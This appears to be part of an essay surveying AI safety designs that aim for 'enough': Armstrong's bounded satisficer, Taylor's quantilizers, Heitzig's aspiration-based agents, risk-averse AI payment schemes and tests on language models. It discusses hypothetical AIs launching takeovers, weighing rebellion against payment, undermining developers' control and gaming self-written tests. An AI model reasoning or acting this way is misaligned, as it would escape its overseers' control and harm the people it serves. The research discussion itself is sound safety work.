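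Armstrong's *Not all non maximisers become maximisers* (2017) also showed that an agent can avoid both maximizing and satisficing. It defined a "doubly bounded satisficer", which tries to keep its expected utility between a lower and an upper limit. Suppose the agent sees two random numbers between 0 and 1 and has to take one as its utility. Always taking the larger gives an average of 2/3, while choosing at random gives 1/2. If the permitted range is a narrow band around 1/2, choosing at random keeps expected utility within it, but maximizing doesn't. If the band is around 2/3, the agent has to maximize or come very close to it.

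The upper limit applies only to the average, however, so it doesn't rule out extreme plans. Suppose the stamp collector has to keep its expected total between 90 and 110. It could use a random number to launch a takeover worth a million stamps with a probability of one in 10,000, and otherwise do nothing. The expected total is 100, so the plan passes. Armstrong recognised that such mixtures were allowed, and he told a reader that the design "isn't really any better" than a satisficer. He also expected the agent to be highly unstable and usually to rewrite itself as something else. The design is a counterexample to the idea that every self-modifying agent becomes a maximizer, but he didn't offer it as a safe machine. Aspiration-based agents, a later family of designs, also aim for a range.

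### What current models do

In a February 2026 LessWrong post, *What concrete mechanisms could lead to AI models having open-ended goals?*, Jemal Young asked how a real system might come to pursue a goal without limit. Young thought this could result from training on open-ended tasks, or from a reward that keeps growing indefinitely with no penalty for taking longer. But Young rejected the idea that a model would become a maximizer to remove its last doubts about success. Young described current models as satisficers that are trained to be helpful and stop when they have finished.

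A commenter replied that models stop mainly because their abilities are limited. For example, they perform worse as the text they are working with grows longer. The commenter argued that a more capable model with the same values would start to maximize. Another commenter expected people to ask for open-ended work anyway, by telling an AI to make things great for them or for humanity.

Young's observation counts against the capped maximizer, which keeps checking its stamps, more than against Armstrong's argument. Armstrong's satisficer rewrites itself because the rewrite is an easy plan that passes its test, not out of doubt, and a model that stops after answering a question may never have considered such a plan. To test Armstrong's argument, researchers would need to give a model a hard task, a clear threshold and the ability to change its own decision rule. Nobody in the discussion cited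 an experiment like that.

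## Whether an AI that aims for enough can be made safe

Miles's satisficer can choose a disastrous plan because it accepts any plan above its threshold, wherever it came from. Designers could therefore control where the plans come from. They could also replace the threshold with a range, so that the agent no longer counts a huge overshoot as a success.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), took the first approach in a 2016 workshop paper, and Miles made a follow-up video about her design, the quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, illustrates the problem with a maximizer that has to win money on the stock market and takes no account of whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer would also look for profitable trades, but it works like this:

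1. It takes its plans from a trusted source, such as a program that imitates what people would do if asked to collect stamps.
2. It ranks the plans by expected utility.
3. It keeps only the best-scoring fraction q, for example the top 10%.
4. It picks one of these at random, in the proportions in which the source produces them.

Discarding 90% of the plans makes each remaining plan ten times as likely as before. In general, no plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely, which gives the guarantee:

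expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm from the trusted source

Harm here is never negative. Suppose one plan in a million from the source is a catastrophe, such as the virus that makes every printer print stamps, and it scores so well that it is in the top 10%. A maximizer choosing from the same million plans would pick it every time, while a quantilizer with q = 10% picks it one time in 100,000. Nobody has to know which plan is the bad one, or even define harm. The guarantee covers the owner's car and everything else that the utility function leaves out.

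Taylor also proved that quantilizing is the best method under her assumptions. *When to use quantilization* explains that it gets the most utility if designers limit how much likelier any plan may become than it was in the source. A simpler method is to draw ten plans from the source and take the best. This also makes no plan more than ten times as likely, but the chosen plan beats only about 91% of the source's plans on average, compared with 95% for a quantilizer that keeps the top tenth. Since nobody can score every possible plan, a practical quantilizer would probably have to work from samples in a similar way.

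The guarantee depends on how safe the imitated plans are. If one in twenty is seriously harmful, the bound on the chance of choosing a harmful plan at q = 10% is one in two, which is hardly reassuring. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, who also worked at MIRI, warned that people may be tempted to lower q because doing so seems to improve performance, while the risk grows, possibly until a sudden failure.

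The risk can also multiply when the agent quantilizes each step of a task separately. If a disaster takes six particular steps in a row, each step can become ten times as likely, so the whole sequence can become a million times as likely. That leaves no useful bound on the one-in-a-million risk. Quantilizing over complete plans avoids this, but the agent then has far more options to consider.

Demski and Garrabrant pointed out that a quantilizer also has no special reason to keep its rule when it improves itself or builds other agents. Armstrong's satisficer has a similar problem, but a quantilizer's designers can at least bound the risk. If people asked to collect stamps would build a maximizer one time in a million, the quantilizer does so at most one time in 100,000. But if the source imitates AI engineers, whose job is to build powerful optimizers, the original one-in-a-million chance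 could be much higher.

### Asking for a result within a range

Jobst Heitzig, a mathematician at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, answered Miles in a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. As he understood the videos, Miles assumes that satisficing has to mean maximizing the probability of meeting some requirement. Heitzig replied that a client can instead ask for an expected result within a range, and the agent can look for any behaviour that achieves this. The client can also ask for a probability of success well below 100%, so that the agent doesn't end up maximizing certainty "through the backdoor". Heitzig's description of Miles's view fits the capped stamp collector better than the satisficer, but the capped collector is a large part of Miles's case, and Heitzig's proposal addresses it.

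Heitzig was one of the designers of an algorithm for such aspiration-based agents, which Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, set out for agents that track several quantities at once. With a single quantity, such as the number of stamps, it comes down to the following:

1. For every situation and action, the agent works out the lowest and highest expected totals it could still reach.
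2. It picks an action by any method the designers like.
3. If the target is within reach after that action, the agent takes it. If not, it moves the target just far enough to fit, and finds a "counteracting" action that misses on the other side.
4. It chooses between the two at random, with probabilities that make the average come out right.
5. When it sees what happened, it sets a new target for the new situation and starts again.

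Suppose the target is an expected total of 100 stamps, and the agent's free choice is a pack of 60. That is too few, so it finds a pack of 120 to offset the shortfall. It then buys the small pack with probability 1/3 and the large one with probability 2/3, which gives 1/3 × 60 + 2/3 × 120 = 100.

Suppose instead that the agent buys a mystery pack, which is equally likely to hold 40 or 80 stamps, and can then add up to 60 loose stamps. Its expected total could be anything from 60 to 120, and the target of 100 is two thirds of the way up that range. After opening the pack, the agent aims for two thirds of the way up the new range.

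| Stamps in the pack | Totals still possible | New target | Loose stamps to buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 to 100 | 80 | 40 |
| 80 | 80 to 140 | 120 | 40 |

The average is 100, as required. A collector with its utility capped at 100 would have bought all 60 loose stamps after opening the small pack, and might then have started recounting its stamps. The aspiration-based agent finishes with 80 stamps half the time and stops there, because a recount or an extra order would bring it no closer to its goal. Dima and colleagues prove that the algorithm meets any achievable target if the agent has an accurate model of a finite world in which it never returns to an earlier situation.

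An agent can meet its target on average and still produce extreme outcomes, as with Armstrong's doubly bounded agent. Heitzig's research group gives the example of an agent that has to restore the global temperature to its pre-industrial level. It could get the average exactly right by randomizing between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect.

So whether the agent is safe depends on how it picks its actions in steps 2 and 3. Dima and colleagues suggest several criteria, such as choosing at random among adequate actions, or avoiding situations from which the agent could make the world very unpredictable. They warn against maximizing any of these criteria, since that could bring back the original problem. Another suggestion is to stay close to a default policy learned from people. That design, much like a quantilizer, relies on a trustworthy record of human behaviour.

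### Is maximizing really the problem?

Heitzig was answering a commenter who said that Miles's videos had changed their mind about such projects. The commenter had come to think that the idea of an agent that optimizes nothing is incoherent. If an agent never makes a circular series of trades that leaves it with less than it started with, and meets a few other conditions, then a utility function can describe its choices. On this view, the useful question is which function the agent maximizes.

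Heitzig replied that one can trivially describe any deterministic program as maximizing a utility function, by assigning 1 to whatever the program outputs and 0 to everything else. But the program didn't find its output by searching for that function's maximum, since the function was written afterwards to fit. This seems right to me. The stamp collector is dangerous because it searches for ever higher scores, and fitting a function to a program's output doesn't make the program do that.

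A second commenter thought the danger was any highly competent agent whose goals don't match ours, whether or not it maximizes. In this commenter's view, a world that is 10% paperclips and 90% other things we don't care about is no better than one full of paperclips. Heitzig answered that people might survive the loss of a tenth of the world. He also thought some mismatch will always remain, because people's goals conflict and no AI could match them all.

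The two came closer to agreement. The commenter accepted that an AI with the goal of making a billion paperclips "wouldn't be nearly as dangerous", although it might still eliminate humanity to improve its odds. Heitzig said his agents aim for a probability of success below 100% precisely to remove that incentive. He also stressed that giving up maximization is necessary for safety but not sufficient, and that nobody, human or machine, should get too much power.

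Heitzig had not seen a formal argument that an agent that doesn't maximize would seek power just as readily as one that does. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem comes fairly close to being one, because it covers any decision rule that depends only on expected utilities. An aspiration-based agent with additional safety criteria would probably fall outside it, which is another reason to think those criteria matter more than the range.

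### What the limits would cost

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's plan for dealing with severe risks from advanced AI, briefly discusses satisficers and quantilizers. DeepMind accepts their premise that finding a harmful way to score well may take more optimization than finding the intended one. But because these designs restrict an agent's planning on every task, including harmless ones, DeepMind expects a significant loss of performance and doubts that they will be worth it.

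A buyer might notice the loss quickly. Heitzig wants an agent that books a flight that meets stated requirements for price, travel time and safety, rather than the cheapest flight. Another forum commenter said they would be pretty annoyed if it booked a $499 flight when an equally good one cost $400.

Heitzig responds to the charge of weakness by arguing that the quantity an agent maximizes is only a proxy for what people want, so maximizing it tends to produce less of what they want. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) similarly argues for a principled limit on how strongly developers optimize general-purpose AI. It warns that under strong optimization, the developer's real utility can start to fall as the measured score rises. If so, a test that measures only the score, which is what companies can most easily compare, will overstate how much is lost by limiting optimization.

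DeepMind's judgement is a forecast, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* acknowledges that most of these limits have not been tested in frontier systems. The exception is a limit on how far ahead training rewards an agent for planning. A coding agent that writes its own tests could learn to write easy ones if training rewarded it for passing them later. Developers can avoid this by rewarding each step separately, according to how sensible it looks to an overseer. This limits the agent's planning horizon, but the agent can still optimize each step.

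### Paying an AI that wants little

Two proposals from 2026 use limited wants differently. They are meant for an AI that may turn out to have bad goals, and the aim is to make a small reward enough to stop it from acting on them.

In *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose training AIs to value each additional dollar, or unit of computing power, less than the one before. They suggest the utility function u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is the AI's wealth in dollars. It rises steeply at first and then gradually levels off just below 1, much like a capped utility function. Suppose such an AI thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and its developers have a 51% chance of keeping a promise to pay it.

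| Choice | Chance of success | Gain if it succeeds | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebel | 50% | The whole universe | 0.5000 |
| Cooperate | 51% | $394 | 0.5001 |

The AI takes the $394, which is equivalent to about 10 cents a day at a discount rate of 10% a year. An AI that valued every unit of resources equally would want more than half the universe. Miles's capped collector was dangerous because it preferred certainty. Here the same preference helps the humans, because cooperating is the more reliable way for the AI to get enough.

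This lasts only as long as the AI trusts its developers more than its own chances of success. Thornley and MacAskill accept that extremely powerful AIs might be nearly certain of success, and hope that weaker ones will first help make their successors safe. An AI can also be too risk-averse, and might then steal $10 with a 99% chance of getting away with it rather than accept a 51% chance of $394.

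In the comments on Forethought's newsletter, a reader worried that such AIs would rebel only when it was too late to stop them, so people would get no warning from failed attempts. The reply was that an AI could be paid to reveal its bad goals, which would warn people without the damage. Another reader thought diminishing returns would stop AIs from using up the world's resources to make sure they had finished a task. I doubt diminishing returns are enough. The capped stamp collector gets nothing from a 101st stamp and still keeps ordering, so an AI also needs to lose something by using up resources.

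*The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, begins with wants that training may create by accident. For instance, an AI trained on rewards might come to want high scores for their own sake, which developers could simply give it. Redwood compares such wants to hunger, a non-moral motive that a good person can have. But most people would lie or steal if they had no other way to eat.

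In Redwood's procedure, developers find a payment that the AI values about as much as a 99% chance of the best cheap thing on offer. They then make this payment for every task unless they catch the AI undermining their control. If the AI is 90% confident that they will keep paying, taking over to satisfy these wants makes sense only if its chance of success is above about 89% (0.99 × 0.9).

The danger is that the AI may also want other things. If a tenth of its motivation is a desire for power, satisfying the other nine tenths could leave that desire to determine its behavior. Finding out what an AI wants is also hard. When Redwood's author tried the procedure on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the model generally denied having preferences. In one of two attempts it reluctantly chose a donation to charity, and in the other it rejected both options.

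### Tests on language models

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested whether language models keep to a target level. They ran each task ten times on each of two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, with 100 steps per run. In the simplest task, the model had to keep a single number near its target. At each step, the number changed at random by −5 to +3, and the model could add to it or wait. Straying more than 10 from the target brought a penalty of 10 points for every unit of distance. Both models mostly kept the number near its target.

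When both models had to manage two such numbers, each with a target of 100, they sometimes pushed one far too high, often after many sensible steps. In the most extreme run shown, GPT-4o mini began adding 15, then 20, then 25, and was adding 325 at a time near the end. It finished 10,978 above the target, where the penalty was almost 110,000 points per step.

This resembles a runaway maximizer, but the model gained only one point for each unit it added, far too little to offset the penalty, and overshooting made success no more certain. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest, among other possible explanations, that the models may have been copying the pattern of their own earlier actions. If so, the run is evidence that a model can fail to stop at enough, but not that it does so for the reasons Miles gives.

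Another task rewarded the models for building up two totals, with diminishing returns on each and a penalty for imbalance. A commenter in Heitzig's discussion had recommended almost this combination, competing goals with diminishing returns, to keep an agent moderate. Yet in one run Claude 3.5 Haiku put everything into the first total from the eleventh step onwards and ended with totals of 1,076 and 154. A hint about balance helped but did not prevent such failures. Pihlakas and Kuriakose chose their examples to illustrate kinds of failure and give no overall rates, so it is hard to tell how common these runs were.

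*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) offered four frontier models gambles with average values from $10 to $10 million, and all four became more cautious as the stakes rose. To avoid the risk, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would give up about 5% of a gamble's average value when that value was $10, and roughly 15% when it was $10 million. Both are far less cautious than the AI Thornley and MacAskill have in mind, whose utility function would lead it to accept about $69 instead of a coin flip for $20 million.

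In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, including Thornley, tried to train this much stronger caution into four open models from the Qwen and Gemma families. They wrote descriptions of a risk-averse character and trained each model to answer as it would with the description in its prompt. They used open-ended situations for training, but in the main test the models chose between gambles with stated odds.

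The results varied a lot by model. The researchers also changed the test's format, for example by replacing the odds with words like "likely" or hiding the decision inside a longer piece of work. On these versions, the best character-trained Qwen models made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained directly on the original format. For Gemma, direct training did as well or better. The larger Gemma model also became too cautious and rejected every favourable gamble meant to check that it had learned the right degree of risk aversion.

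The training also had an unintended effect: all four models showed a stronger preference for immediate reward afterward. The gambles were also hypothetical. Developers can test whether the models stay cautious when offered larger sums, but they can't safely test whether a model would choose $394 over a real chance to take over the world.
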